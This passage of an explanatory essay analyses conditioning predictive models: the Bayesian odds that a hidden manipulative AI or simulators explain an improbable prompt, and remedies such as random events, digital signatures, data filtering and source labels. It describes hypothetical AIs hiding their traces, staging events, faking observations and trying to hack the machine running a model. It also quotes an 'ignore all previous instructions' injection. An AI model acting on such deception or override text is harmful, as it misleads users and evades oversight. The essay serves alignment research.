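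nostalgebraist (2024), in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds that a practical predictor must favour fast computations. A program that simulates a universe, including billions of irrelevant galaxies, before it reaches the data is short but very slow. The beings inside it might therefore have little influence on the priors people use, even if they influence one that nobody can use.

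One reply compared the beings to an expert who is one of ten advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. The reply also defended reasoning about ideal cases first and correcting for the differences later. nostalgebraist answered that this fails when a small difference has a large effect. Air has very little viscosity, but a theory that treats it as zero misses the thin layer of slow air around an aircraft's wing, which engineers have to account for.

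The connection to real systems is uncertain. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use the Solomonoff prior to try to explain modern deep learning. Even if the prior helps explain it, trained models may not inherit the prior's strangest feature.

Matolcsi argues that the Solomonoff prior is not essential. His Oracle only needs to treat simulation as a real possibility, and a model could learn to do so from what people have written about simulation. He concedes that the question is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon.

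The hidden AI in the original dispute does not need the Solomonoff prior either. It lives in an ordinary physical world, so any predictor that gives it some prior probability has to compare it with the religion. If the predictor learned from human history, its data include many strange religions, bans and fashions, and no confirmed case of an AI staging world events. On this evidence, the respondent was right to ask why the AI should be the more likely explanation of a merely odd event. The AI becomes the better explanation when the conditions are so demanding that human oddity can hardly explain them, and the priors determine how demanding they must be.

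### Strange worlds without a deceiver

Some improbable conditions have strange explanations that involve no deception. An argument on the AI Alignment Forum supposes that a model assigns only a one in a million chance (20 bits) to humanity avoiding an AI takeover, and that someone asks it for research from a future in which AI has not taken over. Success by careful researchers then competes with everything else that could have prevented a takeover, such as a war that destroys humanity or aliens who intervene before our AI becomes a problem for them.

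Asteroids the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the probability of such an impact in the next 25 years is about one in four million. If an impact would prevent a takeover, it alone would make up a quarter of the one in a million chance. The user would get no research from that world, manipulative or otherwise, because nobody would be left to write it.

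An asteroid can explain why something did not happen, but the alignment headline requires an achievement, so the competing harmless explanations have to include people or AIs capable of it. One, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote, is that alignment research is generally further along in the document's world than in ours. Another is that the document was written later than the date on it, which gives researchers more time but also gives other people more time to build dangerous AI.

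The paper from a more advanced world might be exactly what the user wanted, but it might also be hard to use, because its authors would be writing for colleagues who already knew the earlier results. They could justify the hardest step of a proof just by naming a theorem that everyone in their field learned as a student.

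## How unlikely can a condition be before manipulated worlds dominate?

The lower the prior probability of a hidden AI, the more improbable a condition must be before that AI explains it better than unusual human behavior does. Hubinger and colleagues derive a limit from this by assuming that a malign superintelligence, if one already exists, can fake any observation a user might condition on. They conclude that if a condition is less probable than the existence of such an AI, the user should expect the model to output what it predicts that AI would write.

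The limit follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. The hidden explanation and the ordinary one are equally probable when m/(1 − m) × s/x is 1. Solving for *x* gives

floor = s × m / (1 − m)

Below this floor on *x*, the hidden AI is more probable than the ordinary explanation. When *m* is small, the floor is roughly *m* × *s*, so each halving of *s* lets the user set a condition that is one bit more improbable.

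| Prior for a hidden AI (*m*) | Floor if *s* = 1 | Floor if *s* = 0.1 | Floor if *s* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in a billion |

A condition with a probability just above the floor still carries an almost 50% chance of manipulation. To keep the risk to at most *r*, a user needs an *x* at least (1 − r)/r times the floor, which is 99 times the floor for a 1% risk. With *m* at 1 in 10,000 and *s* = 1, the condition must then have a probability of at least about 1 in 100, which allows 6.7 bits of improbability instead of the 13.3 at the floor.

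The user could try to lower *m* by describing a world in which AI development has stalled. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a solar flare or a steep rise in the price of computing. Such events make it less likely that someone builds a powerful AI afterwards, but an AI that already existed could have faked the reports. If such an AI can fake everything, *s* is always 1, and no observation can push the probability that it exists below *m*.

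Hubinger and colleagues think *m* could be quite high by the time anyone has a sufficiently powerful predictor, partly because the predictor cannot determine what other AI companies have built. *m* is also higher for documents with later dates. If the predictor gives a hidden AI a probability of 1 in 10,000 today and 1 in 100 by 2040, the floor for a document from 2040 is about 100 times as high as for one from today.

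### The floor that simulations set

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the probability the predictor gives to being in a simulation sets a second floor. If the hidden AI has prior *m*₁ and likelihood *s*₁, and the simulators have *m*₂ and *s*₂, the combined floor is

(m₁ × s₁ + m₂ × s₂) / (1 − m₁ − m₂)

The floor depends mostly on the larger product. With *s* = 1 for both, simulators with a prior of 1 in 500 give a floor of 1 in 499, and adding a hidden AI with a prior of 1 in 10,000 raises it only to 1 in 475.

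Only simulators who interfere count towards *m*₂. A simulation that faithfully copied ordinary history would contain the alignment headline as rarely as the real world does, so *s* would equal *x* and the headline would not be evidence for the simulation over the real world.

Setting a prompt in 1950 lowers the floor set by real-world superintelligence, because nobody then had the computers to run one. It doesn't lower the floor set by simulations, since a simulation can show any date. To stay above that second floor, the user can only choose more probable conditions, which give less control over the world the model predicts.

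### When a risky request is still worth making

A user with no good alternative might reasonably condition on an event below the floor. For this case, James Lucassen's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives the rule that a user should never condition on an event whose probability is lower than the probability of a manipulating AI times the probability of success by other means.

To derive it, suppose that *s* = 1 and that every honest answer leads to success. The odds of success are then the odds of the ordinary explanation, which are *x* divided by m/(1 − m). If *p* is the chance of succeeding some other way, the request is worth making only when these odds exceed p/(1 − p). Therefore

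x > m / (1 − m) × p / (1 − p)

If *m* is 1%, the odds of a manipulating AI are 1/99. If the alternative has a 10% chance of success, its odds of success are 1/9. Multiplying the two gives 1/891, or about 1 in 900. A condition with that probability carries a 90% risk of manipulation, which leaves a 10% chance of success, the same as the alternative.

| Chance of success by other means | Smallest *x* worth asking for, if *m* = 1% | Risk of manipulation at that *x* |
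|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 891 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 in 99 | 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 11 | 10% |
| 99% | None | – |

The rule matches the floor only when the alternative has a 50% chance of success. Someone who will probably succeed anyway should stop well above the floor. In the bottom row, even an event that is certain to happen is not worth conditioning on, because the 1% prior risk of manipulation already cancels the possible gain.

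Lucassen does not expect anyone to need conditions near his limit, and says that using such a condition would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts. His rule identifies requests that are certainly bad ideas, but a request that passes may still be a bad idea if some honest answers are useless.

The alternative can simply be to stop asking the predictor. Each successful request makes stopping a better option, so a user who follows the rule eventually stops. Lucassen imagines researchers who expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect artificial general intelligence in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the chance of solving alignment first is 8%. If each request to a predictor saves five years of research, five requests raise that chance to 24%, then 50%, 76%, 92% and 98%. The second request, which raises the chance from 24%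 to 50%, would be worth a 50% risk of manipulation, while the fifth, which raises it from 92% to 98%, would be worth a risk of only about 6%.

### Asking for results or carrying out the plan

Suppose a government is considering an international research programme with a 10% chance of solving alignment. It could run the programme, or it could ask a predictor for the final report of a programme that succeeded. If the predictor gives a manipulating AI a prior of 10%, and *s* = 1, the chance that the report is honest is

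(1 − m) × x / ((1 − m) × x + m) = 0.09 / 0.19

or about 47%. Asking does better than acting because conditioning discards every world in which the programme failed, and nobody can do that with a real programme. In exchange, the government accepts a 53% risk of manipulation.

Asking beats acting when the expression above is greater than *x*. Dividing both sides by *x* and rearranging turns this into

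m < (1 − x) / (2 − x)

For a plan with a 10% chance of success, the government should ask as long as *m* is below 47%. The limit is 33% for a plan with a 50% chance and 9% for one with a 90% chance. It approaches 50% as the chance of success approaches zero, so asking makes sense over a wider range of *m* for weaker plans. When *m* is 10%, the government should carry out any plan with more than an 89% chance of success instead of asking.

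The calculation assumes that a written answer is worth as much as a successful plan, which is true only of some plans. Lucassen notes that a user can copy a solution out of a predicted world but not a policy victory or a researcher's skill, except for whatever fits into a manual or a long interview. The written answer can also be worth more than the plan. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war that leaves some alignment researchers alive to continue their work. Nobody should start such a war, and the survivors might be unable to use their discoveries, but a user in a peaceful world could still read them.

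The comparison also treats a failed plan and a manipulated answer as equally bad. That fits Lucassen's scenario, in which failing to solve alignment in time is a catastrophe. If a failed programme would only waste money, the government should ask only if *m* is much lower.

### A plan with two steps

Lucassen also considers a plan with two independent steps, both of which have to work. The easy step succeeds 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. With *m* at 10% and *s* = 1, his formulas give these chances of success:

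| Strategy | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ask for both steps in one request | 45% |
| Carry out the easy step and ask for the hard one | 43% |
| Ask for each step in a separate request | 42% |
| Carry out both steps | 9.0% |
| Ask for the easy step and carry out the hard one | 8.9% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from asking for the hard step, which has a 47% chance of an honest answer when requested alone. Adding the easy step lowers the chance to 45%. Carrying out the easy step instead lowers the chance of success by more, because that step fails one time in ten regardless of how good the answer to the hard step is. Lucassen finds that asking for two independent steps together always works better than asking for one and carrying out the other.

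Two separate requests can still be better if both steps are hard. If each step has a 10% chance, a single request succeeds 8% of the time and two separate requests succeed 22% of the time. The single request is for an event with a probability of 1%, far below the floor of 11%, while each separate request is for an event with a probability of 10%, just below the floor. Lucassen's formulas imply that separate requests are better when the two steps' chances add up to less than (1 − 2m)/(1 − m), which is 89% here. In the table they add up to 100%, so the single request is better.

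### Feeding answers back and asking many times

These figures assume that neither prompt contains the answer to the other. Research rarely meets that assumption, because later work builds on earlier results. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 10% chance of success, and *m* is 1 in 10,000. If the user pastes every earlier answer into the next prompt, each prompt conditions on that stage and every earlier one succeeding. The chance of manipulation is then 0.1% at the first stage, followed by 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. Five unconnected requests would have a total risk of about 0.5%.

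The true figures for the chain would be worse, since the pasted research appears to have arrived all at once. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users should divide research into parts that separate runs can work on in parallel. They think this restriction rules out most schemes in which a model solves a hard problem by consulting copies of itself on smaller ones. They also say the improbability cannot compound forever, because the predictor will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier research. That is still a concern, because it might expect that other predictor to be misaligned.

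The risk of a manipulated answer builds up over parallel runs as it does over repeated samples from one prompt. If the predictor gives the hidden AI a 10% chance in each of 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one manipulated answer is 88%. If only the user is unsure about the hidden AI, that chance stays at 10%.

Lucassen points out that a manipulating AI would prefer the predictor to be uncertain. By removing its traces from the internet, it could make its own world look like an honest one. The predictor would then give the AI the same moderate probability in both worlds, instead of a high probability in the manipulated world and a low one in the honest world. On average the AI would be no less probable, but the risk could rise from 10% to 88%. It is an open question how well an AI could hide while also arranging the events that users ask for.

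Hubinger and colleagues mention majority voting as a partial remedy. If each of five runs has an independent 10% chance of manipulation, the chance that most are manipulated is about 0.9%. But the chance that at least one is manipulated is 41%, so voting helps only if a single manipulated answer does no harm before the user compares it with the others. It might do harm if, for example, a predicted AI uses it to try to hack the computer running the model.

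### How much depends on the assumptions?

The least plausible assumption in these calculations is probably that the faker is near-perfect, which Hubinger and colleagues call clearly not fully true. For the research programme with a 10% chance of success, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of an honest report from 47% to 90%, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it to 99%. Lowering *s* helps much less when the requested result is extremely unlikely. If the programme had a one in a million chance of success, the chance of manipulation would still be 99.9% with an *s* of 0.01.

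A second assumption is that any manipulated answer is fatal. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only proofs that a computer can check, so that even a malign author could do no harm. They doubted that this would work, because people can't formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and because both the checker and the people reading the proof can have flaws. They therefore assume, as a precaution, that reading a manipulated answer is always fatal, but they have no evidence on how often it would be. If one manipulated answer in ten caused a disaster, a request at the floor would have a 5% risk of disaster instead of 50%. Lucassen also asks whether friendly AIs might stage events for users to find, in which case some answers from a hidden AI would be welcome.

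Lucassen's third assumption is that no manipulating AI exists in our own world, because if one did, we would already have lost and the choice between asking and acting would not matter. The assumption is sound for comparing strategies, but it makes the results look better than they are. If there is a 10% chance that our world is already manipulated, the 45% for the two-step plan falls to about 40%. The 9% for carrying out both steps falls in the same proportion, so the ranking does not change.

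The assumption also shows that *m* need not match the user's own estimate, because *m* is the probability the predictor assigns to manipulation when our world is in fact free of it. *m* could be tiny if the predictor is well informed and its data contain little sign of a hidden AI, but it could be high if the predictor is poorly informed, even though no such AI exists.

The danger from future AIs is harder to assume away. Hubinger and colleagues observe that predicting the future is safe only if malign AIs are unlikely to appear in it. On its own, the method therefore works only when things were going to go well anyway. It reduces the overall risk only if the user can find conditions that make the predicted world safer than ours and are not too improbable.

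### The predictor's probabilities, not the user's

Every number in these formulas is the predictor's own estimate. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might understand international politics so well that it considers a major nuclear war extremely unlikely. Suppose a user gives the war a 1% chance and the model gives it a one in a million chance. If *m* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is 1, the user calculates a 1% risk of manipulation, but the real risk is 99%.

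Hubinger and colleagues think users can avoid this mistake for future events by first eliciting the model's probabilities. They expect the mistake to be much harder to avoid when the condition describes an alternative version of the present. A model trained on data up to 2022 will give a nuclear war in 2020 a probability close to zero, because the data show that there wasn't one. The user may want to know how probable the war looked in 2019, but the model will also condition on the data from after 2019.

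### Can anyone measure them?

A language model gives the probability of an exact text directly, as the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is a poor guide to *x*, since most of the improbability comes from arbitrary choices of wording. It also doesn't reliably rank events by how likely they are. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under certain conditions, every model they tested usually gave impossible sentences higher probabilities than merely unlikely ones. In one example pair, a car received a parking ticket from "the brake" (impossible) or from "the explorer" (unlikely).

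The user needs the probability of an event, such as any newspaper reporting a solution to alignment this year, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would report it. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that computing this sum is infeasible because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> continuations of 20 tokens.

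*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) developed a general framework for estimating such probabilities, a problem its authors thought nobody had explored for neural models. Yidou-Weng and colleagues train a simpler model to imitate the language model's continuations. They can calculate many event probabilities exactly in the simpler model, but how accurate these are for the language model depends on how well the simpler model imitates it.

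The most obvious way to estimate an event's probability, running the model many times from an ordinary prompt and counting how often the event occurs, fails for rare events. A million runs would almost certainly contain no occurrences whether the probability was 10<sup>−10</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>, a difference of 33 bits.

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. If an altered model writes a certain text 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with methods that fit a distribution to a model's internal activations and extrapolate to rarer cases. For models with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The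 true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat simple counting.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about this study, acknowledges that single tokens and inputs made of independent random tokens are unrealistic, but explains why extrapolation may still be necessary. Importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which can be practically impossible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, though the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random. Similarly, a user may be unable to write a convincing example of a solution to alignment.

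Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the best extrapolation method overestimated their probabilities. Their own method, which divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies the probabilities, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They suggest that safety auditors may prefer a method that overestimates, because missing a possible failure is worse than raising a false alarm. This is good advice for estimating *m*, but overestimating *x* is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an overestimate makes an unsafe condition look safe.

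*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to what a user of a predictor needs. It estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a certain kind of answer, using another model to identify such answers. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to correct for this. Their estimates matched those from simple counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If the same is true of predictions, a user who has measured *x* for one version of a prompt knows little about its value for another.

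Forecasting from smaller tests introduces further errors. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the riskiest of a few hundred or thousand prompts to predict the worst case among tens of thousands. In one set of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough for planning a product's release, but near the floor, a tenfold error can change the estimated chance of manipulation from 9% to 50%.

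*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research in 2025 around beating random sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success with simple neural networks. The researchers estimated the networks' average output from the weights, without running the networks. For rare events, the estimates sometimes had an error below 30% even when the probabilities were 100 times too small for sampling to estimate with the same amount of computation. But the method relies on the networks having random weights, and extending it to trained networks is still an open problem.

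Even a perfect measurement of this kind would give P(*o*) instead of *x*, and P(*o*) includes the hidden AI's share. Reading the samples would reveal many of the jokes and hoaxes, but not a competent hidden AI, whose output is meant to look honest.

A user could still put an upper limit on the AI's share by measuring the probabilities of two events. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to newspapers reporting a solution to alignment within ten years, and one in a million to their reporting it within a month. Suppose it also assigns at least a 50% chance that an existing AI that staged a solution would do so within the first month. The probability that such an AI stages a solution within the ten years is then at most two in a million, twice the one-month probability. The AI would therefore be responsible for at most 0.2% of the worlds in which newspapers report a solution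 within ten years. The assumption about timing is the weakest, since the AI might wait longer than a month.

This method also needs the predictor's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of related events in stock market data, then calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against the answers, which would be zero if the probabilities were coherent. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. A model's internal activations may be a better source than its stated forecasts. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) identified a direction in activation space that separates probable events from improbable ones, and a sentence's position along it correlated very well with people's judgements of how likely the event was. But this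 only ranks events, and the floor requires actual probabilities.

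## How can a prompt or a training set keep the ordinary explanation most likely?

The odds of a hidden explanation are m/(1 − m) × s/x, and people can try to lower them without knowing the exact values of *m*, *s* and *x*. A user can raise *x* by asking for something that an honest world is more likely to contain, or lower *s* by choosing an observation that a deceiver would struggle to produce. Developers can lower *m* by training the predictor on data that make a deceiver less plausible to begin with. Hubinger and colleagues argued for many such remedies in 2023 but did not train models to test them.

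### Asking for something more likely

After discussing random choices, Lucassen and Jermyn agreed that a prompt should use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that specific details are still useful for planning. The probability of a ban on exporting AI chips, for example, is easier to estimate than that of a vague outcome like a slowdown in AI. The user should make that estimate but leave the ban out of the prompt. Suppose AI development could stall in eight equally likely, mutually exclusive ways, one of which is the ban. The ban is then one-eighth as likely as a stall from any cause, a difference of three bits. If a hidden AI can foresee which cause the user will name, all three bits count as evidence for the hidden AI.

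A vague condition can be hard to put into text, since a realistic news report about a stall would mention a cause. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a second model to check whether the condition holds. For example, the user can condition on the second model's judgement that an image contains a dog, rather than on a particular image of a dog. The user then doesn't have to invent details, which might contradict each other or be needlessly specific. The simplest method is to let the predictor write freely and keep only the outputs that pass the check. For an event with a probability of one in a million, this takes about a million attempts per usable output. It also leaves the odds of a hidden AI unchanged, because worlds with such an AI can pass the check too.

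Hindsight could also help users find likelier conditions. Suppose researchers chose project A over project B because a funder missed a train. Project A failed, and they now know that B would have worked. With a model trained only on data from before the choice, they could condition on having chosen B, which was nearly as likely as choosing A at the time. Lucassen suggests looking for such cases, but he could not give a real example because nobody has the necessary hindsight yet. Some risk remains because a prompt that describes the right choice may contain insights that were improbable at the time of the choice.

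The user can also ask for a smaller discovery. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the predictor how people should condition predictors. Human researchers are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so *x* is larger. The user still needs some reason to think that the answer is a prediction of human work. The predicted researchers might also conclude that there is no safe way to condition predictors, after developers have spent years building them in the hope that there was.

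Splitting a project into separate requests raises the *x* of each one, as long as no prompt contains the answer to another. Users could ask for human research on how to divide the problem. But Hubinger and colleagues warn against training the predictor on the combined answers, because that would add AI-written text to its data and make it more likely to attribute later documents to an AI.

### Asking for no more than the model can do

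An unlikely condition is worth its risk only if it improves the model's work. If a predictor can write mathematics no better than a good graduate student, a prompt that describes the discovery of the century will still produce graduate-level mathematics, but with a greater chance that the predictor is imitating a deceiver. A user can look for this limit by starting with a probable condition and making it less probable until the answers stop improving.

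Taking smaller steps can reduce the risk of manipulation. Suppose *m* is 1 in 10,000, *s* is 1, and the answers stop improving once *x* falls to 0.01. A user who divides *x* by ten at each step will notice this at 0.001, where the chance of manipulation is 9%, while a user who halves it will notice at about 0.005, where the chance is 2%. Adding the risks from all the earlier steps brings the total to about 10% for the large steps and 4% for the small ones.

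This method protects users from asking too much of a weak model. A strong model's answers might keep improving past the floor, because the predictor is by then imitating a capable AI that optimizes its work to look good. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider a blunter rule of asking a pre-trained model only for what humans would be likely to produce. They argue that if a request exceeds what any conceivable human society could achieve, the model is essentially certain to predict an AI. They admit that the rule may seem uncompetitive, but think developers will probably need different techniques at different levels of capability anyway.

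### Choosing events that are hard to fake

If a hidden AI can't make an event any more likely, *s* equals *x* and the event raises no suspicion, however improbable it is. The output of a true random number generator, such as one that measures radioactive decay, seems to qualify because no amount of intelligence makes the decay predictable. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests in one of its open questions that people could commit to giving up predictors and carrying out some ambitious plan if a billion-sided die lands on 1. A user would then condition on that roll, which would explain why people did something so unusual.

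Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used a similar device in his proposal for a counterfactual oracle, a type of question-answering AI. A random event occasionally destroys the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle receives a score only when this happens. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on readers.

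The same device could give a predictor an innocent explanation for an otherwise suspicious condition. A user who wants purely human research needs a world in which the researchers don't consult a predictor. But researchers who had a powerful predictor would normally use it, so if they didn't, the predictor might infer that a hidden AI was stopping them. If a random event of known probability had destroyed the predictor's answers, that event would fully explain why the researchers worked without them.

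In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) adapt research on oracles in a way that needs no random event. During training, they would ask their predictor only hypothetical questions, such as how probable an event would be if the predictor answered with a certain number. The predictor would then have no incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. They say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

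The main objection to random events is that a prompt can contain only a report of the number, and someone may have faked the report or the generator. Let *f* be the probability that a hidden AI can do this. It then produces the report whenever it can fake it, and otherwise has to rely on chance:

s = f + (1 − f) × x

| Probability of the random event (*x*) | Likelihood ratio if *f* = 0 | If *f* = 1% | If *f* = 100% |
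|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | About 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | About 10 million | 1 billion |

The billion-sided die is therefore a poor choice unless the chance of faking the roll is about one in a billion or less. With an event that has a probability of 1 in 100, the chance of faking can be much higher. The last column applies to anyone running a simulation, since they can make the generator show whatever they like. Random events can therefore lower the floor set by a hidden AI, but not the one set by simulators.

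Digital signatures are also hard to fake, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding signed testimonials from alignment researchers. These would rule out most hoaxers, though perhaps not an AI that can steal keys or persuade people to sign. The user can't forge the signatures either. Real researchers could agree to sign false statements for use in prompts, but their signatures would then no longer be good evidence for a predictor with information about the arrangement.

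### Making deceivers less plausible

A predictor trained only on text from before 2016 would have little evidence that a superintelligence already existed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using such a model to predict events only up to the present. The relevant *m* is then the probability that the model gives to a hidden AI in the past. This approach limits users to conditions that a past world could meet, and developers lose much of the data that makes a model capable. Developers could reduce that loss by collecting datasets now that will still be large enough for training many years later.

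A model trained on older data might still predict that AI will appear. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model takes its own existence into account, it could infer that every version of the past leads to somebody building it. Training on recent data and then asking about the past is a poor substitute, because the data will include later events that contradict the condition.

Developers could instead keep recent data but remove the text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely. Lucassen notes that this would also make the model less capable, so the research it produces might not be good enough. Alignment research could suffer especially, because it often discusses manipulative AI, and a filter strict enough to lower *m* might remove the knowledge the user needs.

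Filtering can also raise *x*. Suppose a user wants to predict a world in which most chip factories closed in 2020. Developers could remove all the text that shows they stayed open, so that the data no longer contradict the condition. But the remaining text would never mention a phone released after 2020, and the model might infer from this that somebody filtered the data. It could then predict what would get through the filter instead of what would happen without the factories. Hubinger and colleagues say the method works only if the model doesn't do this.

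Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing everything written by AI from the training data, while keeping what humans have written about AI. They hope the model will learn that AI exists but that its text never reaches the data. But if any AI-written text gets through, it is evidence against the rule the model is supposed to learn. Even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to control which rule the model learns. And a superintelligence could get around the rule by persuading a human to write what it wants, which they regard as perhaps the fatal problem.

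A prompt can also reduce the danger by making it more likely that any AI in the predicted world is well-meaning. For example, the user could write that the leading companies have agreed to build AI only by emulating human brains, or that they test each other's systems much more thoroughly than real companies do. Hubinger and colleagues think this could be a useful backup if an attempt to exclude AI fails. Relying mainly on it requires knowing which methods would produce a well-meaning AI. If the predictor gives the named method no chance of working, a report that it worked will raise the probability the predictor assigns to a mistake or manipulation.

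### A predictor that models only its real data source

None of these changes excludes simulators, who can fake the training data as easily as the prompt. This is why Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor with a fixed, physical idea of its "camera". Such a predictor assigns simulators a prior of zero, so only the floor set by a hidden AI remains.

The fixed camera would also help with false labels in prompts. If developers always label the training data correctly, a predictor that models only how those data were collected should treat every label as correct, including a false one supplied by a user. A predictor that models every similar stream of text might infer that users write prompts with false labels.

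Both predictors could make the same predictions on all the training data, so developers cannot tell from a low training error which one they have built.

### Labelling text with its source

A date in the text of a prompt may have little effect. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues took the results as weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

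They propose inserting labels with the true date and web address at random points in the training text. To request an article from 2030, a user would put that date in a label, which the model has learned to treat as reliable. The user could also check what the model has inferred about any piece of text by adding the marker that opens a label and letting the model fill in the rest. If the model gave the alignment headline the address of a humour site, the user would know that it was predicting a joke.

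Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training. Otherwise, the predictor may treat a label with a future date as false. Developers could also train on text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. However, the gaps between consecutive texts would usually be short, and skill at predicting a minute ahead might not carry over to predicting a decade ahead.

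Current models respond to information about sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines models' tendency to accept false claims because the user seems to believe them. Models accepted a claim more readily when the prompt attributed it to a more reliable source, and when a user disagreed with such a source, they sided with the source more often. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two responses share a mechanism.

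This is evidence that labels would affect predictions, but the sources in those prompts were only words that anyone could have written. The experiments don't show whether genuine labels in training would make a model less likely to infer a hoax. Other researchers are developing "source-aware" training, which teaches a model to link its knowledge to particular documents, but they aim to trace claims to their sources.

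### Separating facts from claims

LawZero wants to go further by labelling which statements are established facts, as well as where the data came from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals. It would learn from most text only that a source had made a claim. Developers would label only things like direct measurements and proven theorems as facts.

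The same principle applies to attempts to manipulate the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of an input with an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The Scientist AI would treat the input as a record that someone wrote those words, and would have no reason to obey them.

Lucassen asks how useful it would be to have an "omniscient narrator" who could state arbitrary facts about the predicted world. If this worked, it would greatly lower *s* for many hidden explanations. A user could assume that researchers have solved alignment, instead of assuming that a newspaper said so. A hoax would then have an *s* of zero, and so would a hidden AI that had published a fake solution and had no real one, because in both cases the problem remains unsolved. A hidden AI that had solved the problem for its own purposes would still fit the assumption, and what it published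 might still be a trick. The user would therefore need to ask which method works, not what the published paper contains. LawZero's predictor returns only probabilities, so a separate generator would have to suggest methods for it to assess.

Most text would enter the data as claims, leaving few examples of established facts. LawZero addresses this by making the system consider "X is true" as a possible cause whenever somebody claims X, alongside causes such as a motive to lie. Every claim then gives the system practice in estimating what is true. When asked in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) said that the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift during training, and that he could not completely rule this out. The system might, for example, come to use "X is true" to mean that most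 experts would accept X. He suggested comparing its use of such statements with that of an ordinary language model.

An audience member worried that an attacker could plant false facts in the data. Bengio replied that LawZero would label a statement as fact only when it was sure of it, and would record everything else as a claim by a particular author or website. That would keep many lies from entering the data as facts, but Bengio and colleagues' formal argument still assumes that nobody has selected the data to manipulate the predictor.

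The design doesn't remove hidden explanations from the prior either. Bengio and colleagues want a prior that gives some probability to every expressible causal model, and more to those with short descriptions. This resembles the Solomonoff prior, so critics could raise similar objections to it. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that could carry out a difficult harmful plan to make up only a small part of the prior. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which would have to depart from the correct posterior in a coordinated way. But if that posterior favoured a hidden AI, an accurate predictor would too. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for all the relevant dangers.

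There is no algorithm for the labelling yet, so the case for it is still theoretical. As one possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data and comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances in their own internal activations, often with perfect accuracy, but this is little evidence of whether labels help a predictor separate facts from claims.

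LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Revising one prompt

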